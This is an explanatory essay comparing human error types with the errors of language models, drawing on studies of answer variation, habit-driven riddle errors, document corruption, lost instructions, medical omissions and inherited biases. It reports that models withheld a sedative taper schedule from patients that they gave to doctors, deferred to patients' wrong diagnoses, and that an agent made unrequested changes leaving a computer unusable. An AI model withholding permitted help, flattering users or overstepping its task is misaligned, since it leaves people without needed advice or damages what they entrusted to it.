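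The check also works only when people can use it. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, observers saw wristband printers fail and staff borrow the scanning laptops for other tasks. Spilled liquid medicine made some bar codes unreadable. In those cases the check can't catch a tired nurse's slip, though the ward may be relying on it.

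### Noise between judges

Two competent people can judge the same case differently even when neither is tired or distracted. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They distinguished it from bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. They agreed well on most answers. But some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the question, and the official grading rules do not specify how many marks to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 marks out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8.

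Suppose the three examiners give one such answer 2, 6 and 7 marks, and it deserves 7. Their squared errors are 25, 1 and 0, which average about 8.7. Their average mark is 5, so the bias is 2 marks too low, and the spread of the marks around 5 accounts for the rest:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² ≈ 4 + 4.7 = 8.7

A program that always gave this answer 5 marks would remove the noise but keep the bias, and its squared error would be 4. One that always gave 2 marks would be just as consistent, but its squared error would be 25.

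A fixed algorithm, such as a formula that adds up points for listed features, eliminates noise between judges because the same input always produces the same output. But if two clerks enter the same file differently, the result can still vary depending on which clerk entered it.

Language models sometimes come close to this consistency. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner describes a problem about which jurisdiction's law applies. Human judges answered inconsistently and occasionally made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. In a war crimes case, judges gave some weight to how sympathetic the defendant was, and the models gave none. Posner suggests that this strength may also be a weakness. Ignoring sympathy removed an error only if sympathy should not have affected the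 decision.

### How language models bring variation back

In ordinary use, a language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

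Rounding often makes a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Because computers round numbers, the order of additions can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

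Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one request about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of the additions independent of server load, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A later implementation, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), slowed the system by about 34 per cent on average. An operator who controls the servers can therefore get reproducible answers by accepting slower ones, but someone using a company's chatbot usually can't.

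Variation in a model's answers can reverse a decision. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models who should win in 500 cases on which American appeal judges had split, putting each case to each model 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave the same arguments, much as two judges' opinions might.

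Those models are now old. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to newer models twice, about ten days apart (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The responses were clinically consistent for 94.0 per cent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7 per cent with Grok 4.1. These results do not show that newer models are more consistent than the ones in the legal study, because the questions were different and the legal study's 20 runs offered many more chances to catch a change than two. Xiao and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies had altered the systems between the two rounds.

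When a model acts instead of answering, its behaviour can vary more between runs than a pass or fail score shows. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 simulated hospital tasks. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 a dose, a recorded value or the test it ordered changed. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark failed every run. The model passed only 18 per cent of its runs, so these rates are a poor guide to stronger systems. When token choice involved no randomness, results in the researchers' own setup were exactly reproducible.

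In grading, much of the variation falls on borderline cases, where human examiners also tend to disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a grading model called Jev five times on the same chemistry answers. Its verdict changed at least once on about 3 per cent of them, always where its estimated probability that the answer met the criterion was close to one half. Another judge, the language model Luna, was consistent on 71 of 82 verdicts. Borderline cases don't explain all the inconsistency, though. In the legal study, only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance would produce, so much of the instability was specific to each model.

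Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier clinical research in which phrasing alone changed models' performance by 8 to 50 per cent. Stronger systems seem less sensitive. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested image-reading models on the same questions in four equivalent wordings, and found that strong models mostly gave consistent answers while some weak ones often changed their predictions. A patient who describes the same cough in different words may therefore get different advice.

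A language model's performance can also vary with the time of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20 per cent of the variation in its average score, with a peak-to-trough swing of 14 per cent of the scale. They suspect that providers cut back on computation when demand is high, but they did not show this, and they tested only one model on one problem. If they are right, this is a transformed error, because the output gets worse at certain hours, as a tired doctor's might, but the cause is reduced computation rather than fatigue.

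### The price of consistency

Users can reduce run-to-run variation by averaging several runs, but the average keeps any bias the runs share. To measure both, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repeat runs accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences in the models' harshness accounted for 16.7 per cent. The harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average harshness by about 1 per cent of the scale, compared with a spread of 15 to 33 per cent across eleven models. The gap remained large after Sunkavalli adjusted for the wider spread expected from eleven raters than from two.

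A school that marks all its essays with one model removes the inconsistency between its own examiners. That inconsistency may return on a larger scale if two schools choose different models or one school updates its software. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark on the same essays by 133 points, which would look like a sudden decline in the pupils' writing.

A harsh human examiner affects only the papers she marks, but a harsh model affects every paper. With a pass mark of 600, essays that human markers passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56 per cent of the whole set. The model's consistency made this fault easier to correct. After Sunkavalli adjusted its scores using 100 essays that people had already marked, wrongful fails dropped to 10 per cent, although wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 per cent. These error rates were measured against the human marks,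 which are not a perfect standard.

Asking an AI system the same question again is a weak check on whether its answer is right. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compared how repeatable ChatGPT-4's answers were on cases it had diagnosed correctly and incorrectly. For four of the five kinds of prompt, it found no significant difference, so getting the same answer again did not indicate that the diagnosis was correct.

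Asking several models may not help much either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the Thai bar answers to 26 language models. On the disputed answers, 22 of them gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently reproduced the strict examiner's marks. Using the models would spare candidates from being marked too harshly by chance if the lenient reading is correct, but if the strict reading is correct, the models would overmark nearly every candidate who omitted the decisive section, including those a strict human examiner would have marked correctly.

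## Do AI systems make slips and lapses?

The most common human slip occurs when two routines begin with the same steps. James Reason calls this a "strong habit intrusion". For example, a man driving to the garden centre on a Saturday starts out along his route to work. He needs to turn right at a roundabout where he turns left five days a week. If he is brooding over an argument with his brother, he turns left out of habit and ends up in the office car park. The slip requires that the habit be stronger than the intended action and that the person's attention be elsewhere at the moment of choice.

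Training makes some continuations of a text far more probable than others, so a language model can have the equivalent of a strong habit, even though it has no worries to dwell on.

### A riddle without its trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses an old joke as an example. A cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the paper's altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

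A model that gets the altered version wrong probably does so because nearly all the words in it match a riddle that appears on many web pages, followed by an explanation about the horse. The probability of each next token depends on all the words so far, and training on such pages has probably made the horse answer very likely after this wording. Only the word "Monday" counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar wording makes the horse answer 50 times as probable as the calendar answer, and that "Monday" cuts those odds by a factor of 10. The horse answer is still 5 times as probable. Once the model has written the first words of that answer, the later words have to fit them, so it goes on to explain fluently how the horse solves a puzzle that the altered version doesn't contain.

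Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each on 30 riddles and an altered version of each riddle. The models solved 84.9 per cent of the real riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. A hundred adults did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5 per cent of them, than on the real ones, where they solved 50.5 per cent and often took the words too literally.

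The researchers also checked whether memorised text was responsible by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence for habit capture, because a general weakness in reasoning would not make models fail more often on altered versions of the riddles they know best.

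Two choices in the study's design make the comparison with people less direct. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining volunteers had no habitual answer for it to trigger. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might well say "the horse" too. The models also answered without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With one, they might have caught the word "Monday" in many cases.

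Written reasoning did not fully prevent these errors in an earlier group of models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven of them on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. Prompts that imposed a structure on the reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

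None of these scores measures how often habit capture happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose the questions to provoke it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), contributors edited famous puzzles until the answer became trivial, and were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer. Puzzles filtered this way can show that the error exists, but models will fail on them far more often than on everyday questions. An everyday case might look more like the one Bellay and colleagues suggest, in which an agent has current information about a basketball player but still names his former team.

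### Habitual answers in medicine

Psychologists call fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 clinical questions to provoke it. Medical texts often mention brain bleeds after blood-thinning drugs. One question mentions such a drug but describes a patient who has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. On a similar question, GPT-4o suspected a bleed because the patient's brainwave recording was abnormal, although anyone without a brain would have an abnormal recording. The model o1 suggested measuring an amputee's blood pressure with a forehead cuff, a device that does not exist.

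Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on these questions, while the best models scored 48 to 52 per cent. The models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, applied the same idea on a larger scale with newer models. They built 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the few findings that distinguish two diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Among pairs where the model had solved the first case, GPT-5 repeated the first diagnosis in the second case 52 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43 per cent.

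Chen and colleagues attribute this to strong statistical associations that outweigh the evidence in the patient's case. A simpler explanation for part of it is that a model that cannot tell two similar diseases apart will give the same answer to both cases and be right about one of them. The models solved only 42 to 54 per cent of the first cases, and the researchers had selected patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. The published rates imply that, in pairs where GPT-5 had solved the first case, it switched correctly in about 29 per cent and moved to a third disease in about 19 per cent. The moves to a third disease look more like uncertainty than habit. However, in over a third of its errors GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms, which is what habit capture would produce.

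If a physician made these errors, many would be rule-based mistakes, because the patient is an exception to the familiar rule. The riddle is a clearer case, since anyone who reads "Monday" has all the information needed to answer correctly.

### Actions on the wrong target

A clerk who means to delete one file but clicks on the one next to it has made a slip. AI agents that operate computers can also make changes that nobody asked for. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable.

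Such an outcome is not enough to show that the agent made a slip. The agent may have altered the wrong setting, or it may have carried out a bad plan correctly. The tool can also be at fault. Bellay and colleagues imagine a command labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. An agent that used it would be taking the action it planned, and the misleading label would be a latent condition.

Document editing provides better evidence, because researchers can compare the changes a model made with the changes it was told to make. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) did this with pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The researchers chained ten such pairs, making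 20 edits, and scored how much of the original survived.

The three strongest models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged about 25 per cent of the content by the end. The average loss across all 19 models was 50 per cent. Most edits were almost perfect, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once, and these accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the strongest tended to keep it but introduce errors, which are harder for a user to notice.

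By the functional test, many of these are slips. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the model did not have to remember earlier ones. The damage accumulated in the document, like copying errors in a manuscript. Laban and colleagues did not give the same work to human clerks, so their study does not show how people would compare. The models are also improving fast. GPT-4o preserved 14.7 per cent of the content, and GPT-5.4, released about 16 months later, preserved 71.5 per cent. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost essentially nothing.

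### Typing and arithmetic

Software removes some execution errors. A program that transfers a dose from one database to another cannot mistype a 5 as an 8, and a calculator multiplies correctly even when its user is bored. This matters because most of the errors made by the students in Allwood's study were in execution.

A language model gets this benefit only when it passes the job to ordinary software. If it writes out a number itself, it generates the digits as tokens and can get them wrong. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe's 200 grams of butter turning into 800 to explain why their scoring penalises some tiny changes heavily. When they gave GPT-5.4 tools for reading files, writing files and running code, it used code alone for 45 per cent of its edits and wrote out the files itself for 49 per cent. The older GPT-4.1 used code alone for 10 per cent.

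With the tools, GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and three other models also did worse. The edits required some understanding of the text, such as deciding which category an expense belongs to, so a short program could not do them alone. Using tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to process. The set-up was basic, and a more refined agent might do better. Code will do calculations such as adding a column of figures correctly, but the total will still be wrong if the model selects the wrong column.

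### Instructions lost along the way

Human lapses often happen when someone has to remember an intention while doing something else. A nurse means to recheck a patient's blood pressure in an hour, a relative stops her in the corridor, and she forgets. A language model receives its instructions as text, which doesn't decay the way human memory does. An instruction can still get lost if the software cuts or summarises old text to save space. It can also remain in the text but have too little influence on the answer.

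In an earlier study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have divided 60 by 20 and answered "three hours". It then has to abandon an answer that is already part of the conversation.

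Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the instruction was split across separate messages. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their normal score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. Performance suffered with as few as two turns in the models they tested for this. The models mainly became less reliable. A model's best attempts at a given problem got only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

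Part of this looks like forgetting, because the models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. But a person who had only forgotten a condition would usually correct the mistake once someone repeated it. When the simulated user restated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, recovering only about half of the loss from its original 93.0. The rest of the loss probably comes from the model's tendency to build on its own earlier answers, even when they are wrong.

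Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misreads what the user wants from an incomplete request, rather than lacking ability. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop. On their account, the error is more a misunderstanding than a lapse. A human assistant who heard only "How long before Jay's ready?" would probably ask a clarifying question before working anything out.

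Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39 to 33 per cent in a repeat of the experiment by Laban's team. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking up reference documents improved models' answers, but that they still did worse when the question came in pieces.

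Conversations with real patients show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on their first follow-up. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so lost information may not explain all of the decline.

The strongest models are less affected when software compresses the old text. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether agents could still use evidence from earlier in a long conversation, before and after compression. GPT-5 was correct on 76 of 100 items both before and after compression. Among the open models, one version of Qwen performed 43.1 per cent worse after compression, and a smaller version performed 98.1 per cent worse. GPT-5 sometimes used a tool to look up the earlier material.

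### Omissions in medical advice

Omissions are the main source of serious error when language models advise doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 test cases based on written questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, a panel of physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model makes an error of omission when it leaves out an appropriate action, and an error of commission when it recommends a harmful one.

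The study's updated results, from 2026, cover 20 language models and four tools built for clinicians. If a doctor had followed the advice unchanged, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the systems' severe errors.

"Omission" describes only the form of these errors, and a lapse is only one possible cause. Some answers were probably too short. When the researchers added a prompt that encouraged complete advice, the general-purpose models did better, which suggests that they already had some of the missing knowledge. The automatic grader also often counted advice as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues think it plausible that neither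 the models nor general physicians treat these as part of a consultation.

Other omissions look like withholding. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose safely, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give a schedule in all five attempts, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times, so it was evidently able to draw one up.

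Gringras found the same tendency in all five models he could compare. On steps that might conflict with safety training, patients were 13.1 percentage points less likely than doctors to get the critical advice. On other steps there was no significant difference. The study used scenarios that had already triggered caution in several models, and the patient's and doctor's versions differed in wording and detail as well as in who was asking. The size of the gap also depends on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main grader, and it graded its own answers too. When an independent model graded the answers, the gap was smaller overall and almost zero for Opus on average, although the contrast in the alprazolam answers is clear from reading them.

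Doctors also omit things, even when they have been given good advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Those with access to AI did better, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had just given them.

### Haste, distraction and length

People make more slips and lapses when they are hurried or distracted. If the same conditions triggered slips and lapses in AI systems, the case for calling these errors inherited would be stronger.

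A short reasoning process is the closest thing to haste in a model. Letting a model reason for longer might well help with the cowboy riddle, but it does not help with every error. In the conversation experiments of Laban and colleagues, the two reasoning models did about as badly as the others. Their answers were longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Human distraction has a closer counterpart in AI systems. The editing experiments normally included related but irrelevant files, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. But only material in the input has this effect, so a user can remove the distraction completely by taking the files out.

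The machine errors also depend on factors, such as document length, that matter less to a person with the page in front of her. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 59.9 per cent of documents ten times as long. A clerk would also make more errors in a longer document, but would not normally damage paragraphs she had no reason to touch.

| Failure | More likely in people when | More likely in models when | Outcome |
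|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer to an altered question | A habit is strong and attention is elsewhere | Training data contain the original many times | Transformed |
| Unwanted change while editing | They are hurried, tired or interrupted | The document is long or irrelevant files are present | Transformed |
| Lost instruction | There is a delay or an interruption | It arrives mid-conversation, or after a wrong answer | Transformed |
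| Follow-up advice left out | They regard it as someone else's job | The prompt does not ask for complete advice | Possibly inherited |
| Advice withheld from a patient | They fear being blamed | Safety training penalises risky answers more than omissions | Probably relocated |
| Typing error or miscalculation | They are hurried or bored | Ordinary software does not do the work | Removed if it does |

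The two medical omissions are the least certain entries. Models may have learnt from doctors' own writing to leave out follow-up advice, but nobody has traced the omission to that source. Withholding counts as relocated if developers caused it by penalising dangerous answers more heavily than missing ones, as Gringras suspects. He compares it to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the law is more likely to punish them for failing to order a test.

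Habit capture is the hardest to classify. Frequency drives it in both cases, since the driver has turned left hundreds of times and the model's training data probably contained many copies of the cowboy riddle with the answer "the horse". But only the driver's error also requires distraction. The web pages containing the riddle were correct, because "the horse" is the right answer to the original version. The model applied that answer to the wrong question, so the error is transformed, even though its source lies in human text. A developcould test whether the riddle is the source by training two copies of a small model, one with the riddle in its data and one without, and asking both about the cowboy who leaves on Monday.

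## Do AI systems take over human errors of judgement?

In a mistake, unlike a slip, the plan itself is wrong, and a machine can follow a wrong plan perfectly. In March 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a joint in the middle. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports Cruise's explanation that the software estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected data from the car's laser sensor, which had detected the bus correctly.

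This error has the form of what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, because the software applied an assumption that holds for most buses to a bus that was an exception. People make such mistakes too, as when a driver overtakes a lorry and pulls in too early, assuming it has no trailer because lorries of that type rarely tow one. But a person behind the bus would have seen where it ended, and nothing in Cruise's explanation suggests that the software learnt its assumption from human drivers.

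Many laboratory tests of biased judgement instead target knowledge-based mistakes, with questions such as how much to spend on a new kind of project. It is often hard to tell whether a language model worked out its answer or recalled one.

Human mistakes can enter a model in four ways. The text or code it learns from may contain them. People may label its training examples wrongly or with bias. People may reason badly in the demonstrations they write for the model to imitate. The people who rate the model's answers may prefer mistaken ones.

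### Bugs in the training code

Programmers keep a record of the bugs they correct, so researchers can check whether a model repeats them. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 faulty lines that programmers had replaced in open-source Java programs. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with both the bug and the correction. One program needed an iterator (a tool for stepping through data) for each of two objects, p1 and p2. The programmer had created the second iterator from p1 instead of p2, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

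GPT-4o wrote the old bug character for character in 152 of the 546 places, and the correction in 151. When its line resembled the bug more than the correction, it was an exact copy of the bug 83 per cent of the time. Across the seven models, 415 of 1,043 such lines were exact copies, or about 40 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 44 per cent.

Those figures come only from places where a person had already made a mistake, so they do not mean that models write one bug for every correct line in general. The preceding code may also contain no hint of a problem that somebody discovered much later. GPT-4 matched the correct code exactly in 12 per cent of cases at these bug-prone places, and in 30 per cent of cases on ordinary lines with a similar structure.

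An exact match doesn't prove copying either. A short line that seemed natural to a programmer may also be the most probable continuation for a model that has never seen it. In *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched the public code their models had trained on for 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their corrections, to separate the two explanations. For 67 per cent of the pairs, they found neither version. The models still wrote the bug more often than the correction in these cases. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on having seen the particular bug. They suggest that these bugs look "natural" to a model because they resemble common habits in human code.

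The models did worse when they had seen the bug. The table shows how often one of the models, StarCoder2-7B, gave the correction a higher average probability per token than the bug.

| Version found in the training code | Pairs where the model favoured the correction |
|---|---|
| Only the correction | 62% |
| Neither | 57% |
| Both | 51% |
| Only the bug | 44% |

This comes close to the test of changing the source and seeing whether the error changes, but it is not a true experiment because the groups of bugs differ in other ways. Bugs that appeared in the training code without their correction had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project), more than twice as long as bugs for which only the correction appeared. The longer-lived bugs may have been subtler, so any programmer or model would be more likely to accept them. The models were also small, with at most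 15 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the systems programmers now use.

The evidence that AI systems inherit bugs from human code is stronger than the evidence for most other claims of inheritance. An inherited bug can also become a different type of error. A programmer who wrote p1 instead of p2 probably made a slip. A model that has learnt the faulty line as a pattern and applies it again is making something closer to a rule-based mistake, which more attention while writing would not necessarily prevent.

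### Labels that share a bias

Labels are the answers that people attach to training examples. IEEE Spectrum describes how self-driving software learns from images labelled as cars, pedestrians or trees. A model can often learn the right answer despite random labelling errors. Suppose labellers mark 10 per cent of pedestrians as something else, with no pattern to which ones. For any kind of pedestrian, 90 per cent of the labels are still right, so a model that learns the most probable label will usually output "pedestrian".

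If the labellers always mark people in wheelchairs as cyclists, however, the model will learn to do the same, and more images from the same labellers will not correct it. A test on held-back images will not reveal the fault either if those images have the same wrong labels.

Expert judgement can be biased in this consistent way. In Caplan, Posner and Cheney's experiment, for example, anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. If a hospital used such ratings to train a program to detect poor care, the program would learn to judge care partly by its outcome.

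GPT-4 showed an extreme form of this hindsight bias. *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested AI models on medical cases designed to trigger ten biases. GPT-4 answered each case as 500 invented clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025). It rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85 per cent of answers when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well. The experiment did not trace the bias to labels, and GPT-4 could equally have learnt it from case reports whose writers already knew the outcome.

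### Demonstrations

A language model first learns to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on instructions paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. People wrote many of these answers, so the model might pick up their habits of reasoning as well as their style.

Belief bias is the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is bad logic, since the same steps would prove that cows are flowers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports how this bias changed when two models went through instruction tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, T5's score on one belief-bias test rose from −0.03 to 0.50. OLMo, which was trained on different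 text and different demonstrations, fell from 0.04 to −0.32 on the same test.

To test whether the demonstrations caused the biases, Itzhak and colleagues swapped them. They tuned each model on its own set and on the other model's set, three times each with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models. Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations were not the main source. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

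Grouping the models by pretraining separated them better than grouping them at random, but the groups still overlapped considerably. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by demonstrations and 0.014 for random grouping.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Their experiment supports this insofar as much of the pattern was fixed before tuning began. It doesn't show that the pattern came from human text, because T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Separating these factors would require pretraining the same model on different texts, which the researchers considered too expensive. T5's scores also show that a bias can be almost undetectable until tuning brings it out.

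### Answers that people prefer

Developers also adjust models towards answers that human raters like. The best evidence that this can distort judgement comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the others, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people.

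People also have this omission bias, but it was stronger in the models. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which the human participants were not. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, and then asks whether to keep quiet about it. A model that answers "no" both times has given opposite advice. Cheung and colleagues replicated both results with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, then with everyday problems from Reddit and another 491 participants.

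Their last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The chat version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version, which had no chat training, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore came from training for good conduct as a chatbot, not from learning from people's recorded choices. Maier blames efforts to match "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

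By the definitions used here, the exaggerated omission bias is probably inherited from human goals. Someone who rates a chatbot's moral advice may well prefer caution to a recommendation that could go badly wrong. The bias towards "no" is a new error because the people in the study did not make it, though human preferences may have produced it. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings, since chat training commonly combines them with written demonstrations.

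This result and Itzhak and colleagues' finding that tuning mattered less than pretraining could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias across instruction-tuned models, whereas Cheung and colleagues compared one model with and without chat training. A model could get most of its biases from pretraining and still acquire a few strong ones later.

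Moral tests of language models are also sensitive to small changes in format. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues' results than to most, because the biases they found persisted across several rewordings, but the size of those biases may still depend on the format.

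A preference for agreeable answers could lead a model to repeat a user's mistake in its advice. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients suggested a wrong diagnosis to six models. Between 47 and 81 per cent of the models' errors then matched the patient's suggestion, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 7 to 9 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some deference makes sense because patients are sometimes right about their condition, but a doctor also has to notice when they are wrong.

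### Framing, base rates and anchoring

Tests of classic biases allow the most direct comparison with people. In a framing test, two descriptions give the same facts in different words. Wang and Redelmeier described lung cancer surgery by either its survival rate or its death rate. Petrova reports that GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75 per cent of answers when given the survival rate and 12 per cent when given the death rate. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier studies of a similar question. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the same case, and on some others it leaned in the opposite direction from people.

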